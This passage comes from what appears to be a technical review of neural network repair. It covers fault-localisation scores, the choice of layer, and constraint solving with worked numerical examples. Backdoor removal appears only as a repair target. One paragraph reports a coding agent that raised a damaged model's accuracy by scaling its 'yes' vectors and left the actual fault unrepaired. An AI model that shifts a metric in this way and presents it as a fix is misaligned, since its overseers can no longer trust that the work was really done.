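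In a fixed network, a gradient measures the effect of a very small intervention, so Sun and colleagues overstate the contrast when they argue that gradients reflect statistical correlations whereas their method, CARE, finds causes. In practice, CARE differs in that it can measure the effect of a large change, including one that turns other neurons on or off, but its result then depends on the choice of β. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) reviews CARE alongside CCBR, a method that traces counterfactuals (what the network would have done if a neuron had behaved differently), and concludes that key challenges remain for causal repair.

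Testing neurons one at a time can also miss shared responsibility. Suppose the network gives a wrong answer whenever either of two neurons is on, and both are on. Turning off just one leaves the answer wrong, so neither appears to contribute to the error.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, account for shared responsibility. If neurons are turned on one at a time, a neuron's Shapley value is the change in the output when its turn comes, averaged over every possible order. In the two-neuron example, whichever neuron comes first produces the error. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of ½.

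Exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, so SHARPEN, the method proposed in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, approximates them with Deep SHAP. Deep SHAP replaces each non-linear function in the network with a linear approximation, based on the difference between a neuron's actual output and its output on reference inputs. This lets it pass contributions back from the output to the neurons in a single backward pass, whereas sampling-based approximations need thousands of runs.

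SHARPEN doesn't rank neurons by these contributions directly. For neuron j it calculates

score(j) = |S_faulty(j) − S_clean(j)|,

where S_faulty(j) is the neuron's approximate Shapley value in the faulty network and S_clean(j) is its value in a clean network given the same input. The average score over a layer decides which layers to examine, and SHARPEN takes the highest-scoring neurons within them. To get from neurons to weights, it multiplies each incoming weight by its input and looks for large products, which is the same calculation as Arachne's forward impact. In the paper's illustration, a weight of 0.73 and an input of 1.62 give a product of about 1.18, and the weight becomes a candidate for repair.

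The "responsible" weights here are those changed by whatever made the network faulty. This definition suits researchers studying backdoors, who can keep a copy of the network from before the attack. An engineer with such a copy could use it instead of repairing the faulty one, and for ordinary misclassifications no clean version exists. The paper describes its approach more generally as contrasting failing and benign inputs, but its published algorithm takes both a clean and a faulty network.

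### Bounds from formal verification

*VeRe* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calculates the "repair significance" of neurons using linear relaxation, a formal verification technique, to depend less on the quality of the failing inputs. Linear relaxation considers a whole region of inputs at once. For each neuron that may be on or off within the region, it replaces the bend in the ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below. The bounds on the output are then weighted sums, and each neuron's weight in these sums shows how strongly it can affect the bounds.

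The small network shows how this differs from a gradient. The inputs with x0 between 1 and 1.5 and x1 between 1 and 2 form a region with the passing input (1, 1) at one corner and the failing input (1.5, 2) at the opposite corner. Within this region, the sum entering N2 is −2.75x0 + 2.5x1, which ranges from −1.625 to 2.25. The upper bounding line for N2 rises from 0 to 2.25 over that range, so its slope is about 0.58. At (1, 1), N2 is off and the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, but the bounding line's slope is still positive, so N2 counts as a neuron that could affect the answer nearby.

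*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the same reason for preferring these coefficients to gradients, though it is about verification rather than repair. It also addresses their weakness, which is that a neuron may score highly because the approximation is loose. The straight lines allow combinations of neuron outputs that no real input produces, so a bound can indicate an error that cannot happen.

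Ma, Yang and colleagues report that VeRe cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 98.47% to 0.38% on average, with a 0.9% loss in performance. Those figures are for the whole method, which also optimises the selected neurons, so they don't show how much of the reduction came from the scoring.

### A score for Transformers

RepTran scores the neurons in a Transformer's feed-forward blocks, which each have two fully connected layers with an activation function between them. Ishimoto and colleagues start from the idea that a neuron's output may vary more, or less, across misclassified inputs than across correctly classified ones. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on three correctly classified inputs and 0, 1 and 2 on three misclassified ones. Its average is 1 in both cases, but its variance rises from 0.01 to 1.

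RepTran also includes covariances, which measure how far each pair of neurons varies together. If C(i, j) is the covariance between neurons i and j, and C(i, i) is the variance of neuron i, then

VDiff(i) = | Σⱼ |C(i, j)| on correct inputs − Σⱼ |C(i, j)| on misclassified inputs |.

RepTran scores each neuron by multiplying VDiff by MisAct, the neuron's mean output on misclassified inputs, after rescaling both to between 0 and 1. A neuron therefore scores high only if its variability differs between correctly classified and misclassified inputs and it is strongly active on the misclassified ones.

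Every weight in the block connects to exactly one of these neurons. For each weight, RepTran multiplies the forward impact and the gradient, both as defined by Arachne, separately by that neuron's score. It then rescales the two products, averages them and selects the weights with the highest averages. Computing the neuron score takes only one forward pass per input. The whole selection took 17.6 seconds on average, slightly less than Arachne's 21 seconds.

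Ishimoto and colleagues had to estimate VDiff's covariances for the block's 3,072 neurons of this kind from as few as 14 misclassified images. Such estimates are noisy, and because the formula sums absolute values, the noise accumulates instead of cancelling.

Their own tests suggest that VDiff adds little. Dropping it from the score didn't significantly change the repair rate or the break rate on either of two datasets, while dropping MisAct significantly lowered both rates on one of them. Shifting the balance between forward impact and gradient also made no significant difference, whether forward impact counted for 10%, 50% or 90%.

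### Why the largest contributor may be the wrong weight to edit

A weight's contribution to an error depends on its current value, while the effect of changing the weight depends on how active the neuron before it is and how strongly the neuron after it influences the answer. The table compares these two quantities for the small network's failing input. The last column gives the change to each weight that would, on its own, put class 0 ahead by 0.1.

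| Weight | Current value | Amount carried | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1→N3 | 3 | 8.25 | +0.073 |
| N0→N2 | 2 | 5 | −0.010 |
| N1→N2 | −1.5 | −4.125 | −0.009 |
| N0→N3 | −0.5 | −1.25 | +0.080 |
| N3→y0 | 2 | 14 | +0.014 |
| N3→y1 | 1.5 | 10.5 | −0.014 |
| N2→y1 | 2.5 | 2.1875 | −0.114 |
| N2→y0 | −1.5 | −1.3125 | +0.114 |

Among the four weights into N2 and N3, the weight from N1 to N3 carries the most, but it needs eight times as large a change as the weight from N1 to N2. This is because raising N3 by 1 moves the lead by only 0.5, while raising N2 by 1 moves it by 4. Gradients reflect this difference, so ranking the eight weights from largest to smallest gradient size also ranks them from smallest to largest required change. The two rankings match only for a single failing input and for changes too small to turn a neuron on or off.

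Even a small change to the weights can break correct answers, because the same weights also produce those answers. N2 adds 3.5 to class 1's lead on the failing input, which pushes it toward the wrong class, but it also adds 10 on (0, 1) and 21 on (−1, 1), which belong in class 1. NNrepair's score partly accounts for this by subtracting what an edge carries on passing inputs, but an edge can carry the same amount on two inputs and be far more important to one of them. The constraints from passing inputs protect correct answers more directly.

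There may also be no single set of responsible weights, as the two possible repairs of the small network suggested. Ishimoto and colleagues provide further evidence by comparing RepTran with ArachneW, a version of Arachne that selects a chosen number of weights by averaging its two scores. The median Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights selected by both methods by the number selected by at least one, was 0.13. If both methods select the same number of weights, that means they share about 23% of their selections.

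The two methods chose mostly different weights but had similar success. RepTran's repair rate was significantly higher in only one of eight comparisons. In a further comparison that included a solver-based method, only five test errors across all 18 targets were corrected in every run by RepTran alone, and only five by ArachneW alone. Many different sets of weights can evidently correct the same errors. Scoring took less than 4% of RepTran's total running time, so it is practical for an engineer to try another score if the first set of weights gives a poor repair.

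## Choosing the layer and the number of weights to edit

After ranking the weights by score, an engineer still has to decide how many of the top-ranked weights to edit and which layer to take them from. The small network doesn't need a ranking, because a small change to any one of its twelve weights, in the right direction, corrects the failing input (1.5, 2) without changing the other four answers. The two classes are tied on the failing input and every weight affects the tie, while on the other inputs the correct class leads by at least 0.75. Ranking matters more in large networks, where most weights have very little influence on any given error.

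### Scored weights against random ones

Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne's localisation on classifiers of clothing, traffic signs and everyday objects, which they had deliberately under-trained so that each made many errors. They ran Arachne 30 times per classifier, each time to correct one misclassified training image. A run succeeded if it corrected that image without causing an error on any of 200 inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly. With Arachne's full localisation, 20% of runs succeeded on clothing, 63% on traffic signs and 37% on everyday objects. Choosing which weights to edit by gradient alone lowered success to 27% on traffic signs and 20% on everyday objects, and choosing them at random never succeeded.

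This comparison may overstate Arachne's advantage. As Sohn and colleagues describe it, the two simpler methods selected as many weights as there were failing inputs, in this case one. The last layer of the traffic-sign classifier has about 176,000 weights, so a single random choice was very unlikely to succeed.

The runs with five failing inputs give better evidence that the localisation responds to the error. Over 30 runs on one confusion between everyday objects, Arachne selected an average of 5.4 weights per run but only 86 different weights in total. For random mixtures of errors, it selected 145 different weights.

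Ishimoto and colleagues ran a larger comparison to evaluate RepTran. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, on two photograph datasets, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). The classifiers labeled 91.18% and 86.34% of test images correctly, respectively. The 18 repair targets were the three worst cases of each type of error (confusions between two classes, false positives and false negatives) on each dataset.

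All the edits were to the feed-forward part of the last of the network's 12 blocks. After selecting the weights, RepTran searches for new values by differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Candidates score higher if they correct the failing images and preserve the passing ones, and the failing group counts ten times as much as the passing group. The table shows averages over five runs for each of the 18 targets.

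| Selection method | Weights edited | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Arachne | about 11 | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Random | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

RepTran's repair rate was nine times that of editing the same number of randomly chosen weights, although it also broke more correct answers. Its repair rate averaged 88% for confusions between two classes and 89% for false negatives, but only 48% for false positives. One likely reason is that the false positives for a class belong to many other classes, so a single edit has to move them in different directions.

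Scoring the weights also saved time. RepTran took 476 seconds on average for the whole repair, including the scoring, compared with 609 seconds for a repair using 472 randomly chosen weights. The search stops after ten rounds without improvement, and with well-chosen weights it usually reached a good solution early.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* reports an even wider gap for its method, SHARPEN. On a classifier of everyday objects, editing the highest-scoring neurons cut a backdoor's success rate by 99.1%, compared with 0.5% for random neurons, though SHARPEN had a clean copy of the network to guide it. On a much smaller network that predicts income, editing the highest-scoring neurons reduced racial unfairness by 91%, compared with 36% for random ones. Random selection probably does better there because a small network has fewer neurons to choose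 from.

### How many weights to edit

RepTran and Arachne edited different numbers of weights and also scored the weights differently, so Ishimoto and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers, using ArachneW, the variant that selects a specified number of weights. They summarised each result as the harmonic mean of the repair rate and one minus the break rate. A value of 1 means the repair corrected every targeted error and broke nothing.

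| Dataset | Weights edited | RepTran | ArachneW | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 0.494 | 0.263 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-100 | 236 | 0.910 | 0.853 | 0.097 |
| CIFAR-100 | 472 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.141 |
| CIFAR-100 | 944 | 0.909 | 0.921 | 0.254 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 11 | 0.430 | 0.313 | 0.005 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 236 | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.118 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 472 | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 944 | 0.819 | 0.822 | 0.276 |

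RepTran and the original Arachne perform almost equally well when each edits 472 weights, so most of RepTran's lead came from editing more weights rather than from its new score. The score helps most when few weights are edited. RepTran is well ahead with 11 weights and, on CIFAR-100, still somewhat ahead with 236. Editing 944 randomly selected weights did worse than editing 11 chosen by either method.

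The methods scored almost level but may still differ, because each statistical test compared only nine pairs of results, too few to detect a modest difference reliably. The harmonic mean also changes little when a repair does more damage. With a repair rate of 90%, it is 0.94 at a break rate of 1% and 0.92 at a break rate of 5%, even though the second repair breaks five times as many correct answers. Break rates tended to rise along with repair rates as the number of weights grew, and editing more than about 236 weights added little, so an engineer worried about side effects has good reason to stop there.

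RepTran and ArachneW got these similar results from mostly different weights, typically sharing only about 23% of their selections, or about 109 of 472 weights. That is still far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 472 from the block's 4.7 million weights would rarely share even one. The shared weights may account for much of the repair, but Ishimoto and colleagues did not test them alone. The overlap varied widely, with the Jaccard index ranging from 0 to 0.47.

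Editing more units can make a repair worse. On one backdoored classifier, SHARPEN's overall score peaked at 20 edited neurons and declined as more were edited. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* attributes the decline to unnecessary changes that complicate the search.

With an exact solver, allowing more weights to change never rules out a solution, and the smallest edit either shrinks or stays the same. Suppose class 0 must lead by 0.1 on the small network's failing input. If only the weight from N3 to y0 may change, it must rise by 0.0143. If the weight from N3 to y1 may change too, the largest change needed falls to 0.0071. Allowing all four last-layer weights to change lowers it only slightly more, to 0.0063. In a large network, allowing more weights to change also slows the solver and makes it easier to fit the repair set without correcting similar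 inputs.

### Does localisation predict the best place to edit?

Research on language models suggests that the best place to change a behaviour may not be where the network produces it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could complete correctly, such as the country a city is in. They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the words that name the subject, which lowers the probability of the right answer. It then restores the original internal values around one layer and measures how far that probability recovers. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

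Hase and colleagues then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, working on one layer at a time. Tracing was a poor guide to where edits would succeed. The correlation between recovery and edit success was slightly negative at ROME's usual layer, at −0.13, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that only to 94.8%. However, edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so the last layer probably accounts for much of the layer effect.

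In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at each location in a language model. They found that edits at random locations could work as well as adjusting the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited weights were the source of the behaviour.

Nobody appears to have repeated Hase and colleagues' test on image classifiers. This would mean locating an error, repairing each layer in turn and checking whether the scores predicted the best layer. The comparisons with random weights show that scores can identify influential weights, but not that a layer with high scores is the best one to edit.

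In vision transformers, the last block may not be the best one to edit. Ishimoto and colleagues chose it partly because its neurons had the highest average scores, but they report no repairs in other blocks. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) found through a search over layers that fine-tuning the eighth to tenth feed-forward blocks worked best for correcting one image at a time.

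Researchers who damage a model deliberately can compare an edit with the true location of the fault. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) damaged weights in two models that answer questions about images, then had a coding agent try to repair them. In one run, the agent left the damaged weights alone and multiplied the model's stored vectors for the word "yes" by 1.15. The model had been answering "no" to 94 of 96 yes-or-no questions. After the edit it answered "yes" to 62 of them, and its accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points, although the edit had shifted the balance between the two answers without repairing the fault.

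Location mattered more for a full recovery. In another of Aluguvelly's tests, the damage included noise in the vision encoder, which processes the image first, and rescaled weights in the projector, which connects the encoder to the language model. With only the rescaling undone, the model answered 53 of 96 questions correctly. With the noise also removed, it answered 73 correctly.

### Early layers or late ones

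Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired their photograph classifier at each of ten layers separately, with a repair set of 400 images. Edits to early layers could cause much higher drawdown than edits to later ones, so they suggest focusing on later layers in networks of this kind.

Their other experiments show that the last layer is not always the best choice. They repaired a three-layer digit classifier using images with varying amounts of fog. Editing the second layer lowered accuracy on clear digits by 2.4 percentage points, while editing the last layer lowered it by 5.9. The gains on unseen foggy digits were similar, at 42.9 and 46.0 points respectively, but repairing the second layer took 11 minutes, compared with 18 seconds for the last. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, however, they found a solution only when editing the last layer.

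Ma and colleagues argue for editing early layers, as ProRepair does. They divide a network into early layers, which extract features from the input, and later layers, which use those features to choose a class. Each class has a set of feature values that the later layers assign to it. A large edit to the later layers can shift these sets for every input, so features that used to give the right answer may end up in the wrong set. ProRepair keeps these sets fixed and changes the features of the failing inputs.

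On a traffic-sign classifier with three backdoors, APRNN edited late layers and reduced accuracy on ordinary signs from about 97.6% to between 5% and 20%, while ProRepair kept it above 96%. Late edits did less damage to ordinary accuracy on the classifier of everyday objects with the white-square trigger, where APRNN kept it at 92.9%, about two points higher than ProRepair did. But the model repaired by APRNN classified only 30.2% of unseen marked images correctly, about a third as many as with ProRepair.

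These experiments don't isolate the effect of layer choice. In ProRepair, "early" means everything before the last one or two activation layers, which is most of the network. ProRepair also adjusts the weights by gradient descent, whereas APRNN solves a linear program for some of the weights near the end of the network. Either difference could explain much of the gap, and APRNN might have done better if its constraints had included passing inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur's comparison is also limited because their method holds each neuron's on/off state fixed when it edits a layer. Editing early layers might give different results with a method that lets those states change.

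Both positions can be right, depending on where in the network the error arises. If the failing inputs' values in the last hidden layer are still distinct from those of other classes, a small change to the weights feeding the class scores may be enough. If the early layers have already made the failing inputs resemble another class, an edit to a late layer can correct them only by also changing how the network classifies inputs that do belong to that class. In the small network with swapped inputs, which was an extreme case, no last-layer edit could give (0, 1) and (1, 1) different classes.

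Editing an early layer is a plausible way to repair failures caused by fog or backdoor triggers, because the failing inputs share a cause that a change to the features might remove. The failures on Sotoudeh and Thakur's unusual photographs have no common cause, so an early edit would have to adjust features that all classes use to suit hundreds of unrelated images. This may be why editing an early layer did more damage in their case.

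Layer scores can be misleading when choosing which layer to edit. In a backdoored image classifier, *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* found the largest differences from the clean network in the last two fully connected layers. But a change in an early layer also alters the layers after it, so a high score near the output doesn't show where the fault starts. The score is also an average over a layer's neurons, which can favour layers with few neurons.

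Trying several layers is more reliable than choosing one in advance, and often fast enough to be practical. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired each of ten layers separately with 400 images, which took 67 minutes in sequence or 18 minutes in parallel. An engineer can then choose among the repaired networks by comparing their repair rates and drawdown on validation examples.

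## Writing the constraints and solving for the edit

After choosing a layer and some of its weights, an engineer has to find new values for those weights. NNrepair represents the change to each weight as an unknown δ, writes inequalities for these unknowns, and passes the inequalities to the solver Z3.

### Running the network with unknown weights

NNrepair gets its formulas from symbolic execution, a technique for testing ordinary programs. A tool runs the program with a letter in place of one of its numbers and records each result as a formula. When the run reaches an if-statement that depends on the letter, it splits in two, and the tool records which values of the letter lead down each path. The number of paths can grow quickly, so concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") runs the program on a specific input at the same time and follows only the path that this input takes.

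A network can be treated this way because a ReLU is equivalent to an if-statement that returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses this translation to find the pixels that matter most to a classification and to construct adversarial inputs. Each path through the translated program corresponds to one combination of neurons being on or off.

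NNrepair runs on *NEUROSPF*, a tool that Usman, Noller and colleagues (2021) built for this kind of analysis. The tool translates a trained network into Java so that an existing Java analyser can run it. The user marks some inputs or weights as unknown, sets the range of values they may take, and chooses a solver. In one demonstration with a single unknown pixel, the tool took 54 seconds to find that raising the pixel from 0 to 218 changes a digit classifier's answer from 8 to 9.

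For repair, the unknowns are changes to weights. Each δ is 0 in the concrete run, so the network behaves as it did before the repair, while the symbolic run keeps δ as a letter. The layers before the edited one contain no unknowns, so their outputs are ordinary numbers. For an input x, the sum entering an edited neuron is therefore

original sum + δ₁h₁(x) + δ₂h₂(x) + …,

with one term for each edited weight. Here hᵢ(x) is the output of the neuron that feeds the weight. The expression is linear, which means that each unknown is only ever multiplied by a fixed number. On the small network's failing input (1.5, 2), N0 outputs 2.5 and N1 outputs 2.75. If the weight from N1 to N2 changes by δ, the sum entering N2 is

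2(2.5) + (−1.5 + δ)(2.75) = 0.875 + 2.75δ.

The only fixed numbers in the general formula are the original sum and the outputs of the previous layer, and an ordinary run of the network produces both. An engineer editing a single layer can therefore write the constraints without a symbolic execution tool.

This should save a lot of time. Usman, Noller and colleagues timed runs of 100 images through three networks. An ordinary run took 0.1 seconds for each network. NeuroSPF took 34 and 43 seconds for two networks that classify digits, and 32 minutes for a larger image classifier with 890,000 parameters. Generating the constraints was also the slowest step in NNrepair.

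### Requiring an activation pattern

When NNrepair edits an inner layer, it requires the suspicious neurons to match the activation pattern of the correct class. The sum entering a suspicious neuron must be greater than zero if the pattern has that neuron on, and zero or less if the pattern has it off. These constraints apply to every failing and passing input used for that class.

In the small network, the pattern for class 0 is "N2 off, N3 on", and the edit changes only the weight from N1 to N2. The three inputs that belong in class 0 give these constraints:

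| Input | N0 | N1 | Sum entering N2 | Values of δ that keep N2 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2), failing | 2.5 | 2.75 | 0.875 + 2.75δ | −0.318 or lower |
| (1, 1), passing | 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 + 1.5δ | 0.167 or lower |
| (1, 0), passing | 0 | 0.5 | −0.75 + 0.5δ | 1.5 or lower |

The failing input sets the tightest limit, so any δ of about −0.318 or lower satisfies all three constraints. Usman and colleagues give −0.4 as their solution. It lowers the sum entering N2 to −0.225, which turns the neuron off. N3 still outputs 7, so the class scores become 14 and 10.5, and class 0 has the higher score.

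The published example has two small errors, neither of which affects the solution. Its table gives the new y0 as 13.3 instead of 14. Its constraint for (1, 0) leaves out the ReLU on N0, so it uses −1 instead of 0 as the neuron's output, which loosens that input's limit from 1.5 to 5.5.

The pattern demands a much larger edit than the error requires. As long as N2 stays on, the class scores for the failing input are

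- y0 = 14 − 1.5(0.875 + 2.75δ)
- y1 = 10.5 + 2.5(0.875 + 2.75δ)

and y0 − y1 = −11δ. Any negative δ therefore puts class 0 ahead. A change of −0.0091 gives it a lead of 0.1, while turning N2 off takes a change 35 times as large.

The larger edit causes a new error. The original network correctly assigns the input (0.6, 1) to class 1, with scores of 5.125 for class 0 and 6.925 for class 1, but the edited network assigns it to class 0. Usman and colleagues repair this input next and present it as a typical adversarial input because it differs only slightly from (0, 1).

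For a general δ, class 1 leads on (0.6, 1) by 1.8 + 5.2δ, so the input keeps its class as long as δ is at least −0.346. The smallest edit that satisfies the pattern, −0.318, would have preserved the class, but −0.4 changes it.

Activation patterns are still useful because they specify in advance whether each edited neuron is on or off for each input, which avoids the on-or-off choices that make inner-layer repair hard. If the constraints referred to the class scores instead, two edited neurons and ten inputs would allow up to 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of these states.

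Patterns also divide the problem into smaller ones. Each weight in a fully connected layer feeds only one neuron, so the unknowns for one neuron never appear in another neuron's constraints, and a solver can solve for each neuron separately. In Usman and colleagues' digit classifiers, each neuron in the edited layer had 400 or 576 incoming weights, and NNrepair edited the top-scoring tenth, which gives about 40 or 58 unknowns per neuron. With 10 failing inputs and 110 passing ones, each neuron would have 120 inequalities.

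### Requiring the right class

In last-layer repair, the constraints apply directly to the class scores. For each input, the correct class must score higher than every other class. Ten classes require nine inequalities per input, so NNrepair's basic last-layer setting of five failing and five passing inputs gives 90 inequalities in five unknowns. Many are redundant because NNrepair edits only the weights that feed one class's score. The other nine scores are fixed, and for an input of the repaired class, only the highest of them matters.

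Usman and colleagues use this method to correct the classification of (0.6, 1) after the first edit. They change the weight from N3 to y1 by δ. The table gives the constraints from (0.6, 1) and from the five inputs that the network now classifies correctly.

| Input | Correct class | y0 | y1 | Values of δ that give the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 1), failing | 1 | 5.905 | 5.625 + 3.2δ | above 0.0875 |
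| (1, 1) | 0 | 8 | 6 + 4δ | below 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 2.25 + 1.5δ | below 0.5 |
| (1.5, 2) | 0 | 14 | 10.5 + 7δ | below 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.85 | 8.25 + 2δ | above −3.7 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | −7.575 | 12.625 | any |

Any δ between 0.0875 and 0.5 works. Usman and colleagues' solution is 0.1, which raises the weight from 1.5 to 1.6 and class 1's score to 5.945, just above class 0's 5.905.

The three class 0 inputs set the same upper limit on δ because N2 is off for all of them. Their scores are 2 × N3 for class 0 and (1.5 + δ) × N3 for class 1, so class 0 scores higher as long as δ is below 0.5, whatever the value of N3.

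Without these inputs, δ would have no upper limit, because a ReLU's output is never negative, so raising a weight that feeds class 1's score can't harm an input that belongs in class 1. Limiting the size of δ would not fully replace them, since a limit of 1 would still allow δ = 0.6, which moves all three inputs to class 1.

An inner-layer edit can correct the error on (0.6, 1), although Usman and colleagues turn to the last layer because they think such an edit would not work here. The input has the same activation pattern as (0, 1), which the network classifies correctly, so pattern constraints cannot identify a suspicious neuron. But moving the weight from N1 to N2 back from −1.9 to −1.83 puts class 1 ahead on (0.6, 1) by 0.084 and keeps N2 off for (1.5, 2). If the original repair set had included (0.6, 1) as a passing input, with a constraint on its class, a single edit between −0.346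 and −0.318 would have been enough.

### Finding the smallest edit

An SMT solver normally stops at the first values that satisfy the constraints, so if −0.318 and −0.4 both satisfy them, it could return either. Whether a solution exists can depend on which weight is allowed to change. In *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), when only one weight could change, the solver found a working value for some weights and showed that none existed for others.

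NNrepair keeps its edits small by adding limits on δ to the constraints. In the first worked example, a limit of 0.5 in either direction allows both −0.318 and −0.4, while a limit of 0.3 leaves no solution. An engineer can find a nearly minimal edit by changing the limit and solving again. After starting at 0.5, the engineer would try 0.25 (no solution), 0.375 (a solution), 0.3125 (no solution) and 0.34375 (a solution). These five runs show that the size of the smallest possible edit is between 0.3125 and 0.34375. Any solution within the 0.34375 limit would also have kept (0.6, 1) in class 1.

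Linear programming finds the minimum in one run. NNrepair's constraints are all linear inequalities that must hold together, so solving them doesn't require an SMT solver's ability to handle alternatives. That ability would be useful if, for example, a class had two common activation patterns and matching either one was enough.

The absolute value of δ is not linear, so the engineer adds another unknown, t, requires it to be at least δ and at least −δ, and minimises t. This standard method gives δ = −0.318 for the first worked example. If the edit can change several weights, giving each weight its own t and minimising the sum gives the smallest L1 edit, while using a single t for all the weights gives the smallest L∞ edit.

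A quadratic program minimises a quantity that contains squares, such as the sum of the squared changes, under linear constraints. Solvers can find the minimum in polynomial time when that quantity is convex (bowl-shaped), as a sum of squares is.

The objective affects which weights change and by how much. Suppose both weights into N2 may change and the aim is still to turn N2 off for (1.5, 2). If a is the change to the weight from N0 and b is the change to the weight from N1, the constraint is 0.875 + 2.5a + 2.75b ≤ 0. The constraints from the two passing inputs do not affect the solutions below.

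| Quantity minimised | Type of program | Change to N0→N2 | Change to N1→N2 | Lead of class 1 on (0.6, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | Linear | 0 | −0.318 | 0.145 |
| Largest absolute change | Linear | −0.167 | −0.167 | 0 |
| Sum of squared changes | Quadratic | −0.158 | −0.174 | 0.007 |

Minimising the sum of absolute changes puts the whole edit on the weight from N1, because N1 has the larger output on the failing input. Minimising the sum of squares divides the edit between the two weights in proportion to their neurons' outputs on that input. All three edits leave (0.6, 1) in class 1, although the second does so only because the small network assigns ties to class 1. Here the edit with the largest sum of squares is the safest on an input outside the repair set, so minimising the edit's size is only a rough way to limit side effects.

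Recent methods use similar objectives. In WARP, Hsu and colleagues minimise the sum of squared changes plus a penalty for each failing input that falls short of its target. They allow no shortfall on passing inputs, so preserving correct answers takes priority. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) minimises the changes to the last layer's weights and biases. It allows the last hidden layer's outputs to vary within ranges, so the constraints multiply unknown weight changes by varying outputs and are not linear. The method replaces them with stricter linear constraints. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) repairs one layer at a time with a mixed-integer quadratic program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and can represent whether a ReLU is on or off.

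The objective can also measure the model's error instead of the size of the edit. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* includes an experiment on linear regression models, which predict a number from a weighted sum. A quadratic program minimises the model's mean squared error while linear constraints enforce the required behaviour. This method is guaranteed to find the best repaired model whenever a repair is possible, and it succeeded more often than the two other methods in the comparison.

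AutoRIC (Xinyu Sun and colleagues, 2025) repairs classifiers by expressing the property that needs repair, such as fairness, as a quadratic function of the chosen weights. It then optimises that function under linear constraints that protect the network's accuracy. Hsu and colleagues list it with NNrepair among methods that treat repair as constrained optimisation.

In NNrepair, by contrast, correcting the failing inputs is a constraint. This suits a short list of errors that must all be fixed, because the solver either fixes every one or reports that it can't. An objective like AutoRIC's suits a property for which partial improvement is still useful.

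### Leaving a margin

If the constraint only requires the correct class to win, that class may win by very little. After the last-layer repair, class 1 leads on (0.6, 1) by only 0.04. A strict inequality also leaves the minimisation without a solution. If δ must be greater than 0.0875, any δ that satisfies the constraint can be replaced by a smaller one that also does. Requiring the correct class to lead by at least a margin m solves both problems. In the last-layer example, a margin of 0.1 requires δ to be at least 0.119, which rules out Usman and colleagues' solution of 0.1.

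Margins also protect against rounding. The exact minimum in the inner-layer example is −7/22, or −0.31818…. Rounding this to −0.318 makes the sum entering N2 equal to 0.0005 instead of zero, so the neuron is on and the edit no longer satisfies its constraint. Rounding matters more when a deployed network stores its weights coarsely to save memory, and very small edits are especially easy to lose. If the small network stored weights in steps of 0.25, the repaired weight of 1.6 would round back to 1.5, undoing the last-layer repair.

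*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) argues that rounding after the search changes the repair problem. It analyses a version of repair in which the network must behave correctly for every input in a given set, and finds that choosing weights from a finite grid differs in theoretical difficulty from choosing them from a continuous range. An engineer should round the weights exactly as the deployed network will, then run the whole repair set again.

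Hsu and colleagues set a margin of 1.0 for failing inputs and 0.3 for passing ones. The lower margin is sensible because the correct class may have a small lead on some passing inputs. In the small network, class 0 leads by only 0.75 on (1, 0), so a margin of 1.0 would require the repair to widen that lead even though the network already classifies the input correctly.

Hsu and colleagues' results show how requiring a margin can keep classifications correct despite errors in the constraints. WARP edits an inner layer, and its linear constraints only approximate how the class scores will change. They tested it on two language models and two tasks, judging whether a text is positive or negative and whether one sentence follows from another. All 310 failing inputs reached the required margin of 1.0. Of the 2,000 passing inputs, 16 fell slightly below their required margin of 0.3, but the models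 still classified all 16 correctly. With a required margin of zero, errors of the same size could have changed some of those answers.

Requiring too large a margin can make the constraints impossible to satisfy. In the last-layer example, raising δ increases the lead on (0.6, 1) but reduces it on (1, 0). The two leads are equal at 0.42 when δ is about 0.219, so no δ gives a margin of 0.5 on every input. An engineer can find the largest feasible margin by treating m as another unknown and maximising it with a linear program.

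A larger margin can also harm the classification of unconstrained inputs. The edit that changes both weights into N2 by −0.167 leaves (0.6, 1) exactly tied. Requiring N2's sum to be even slightly below zero would make that edit larger and move the input to class 0.

### What a solution guarantees

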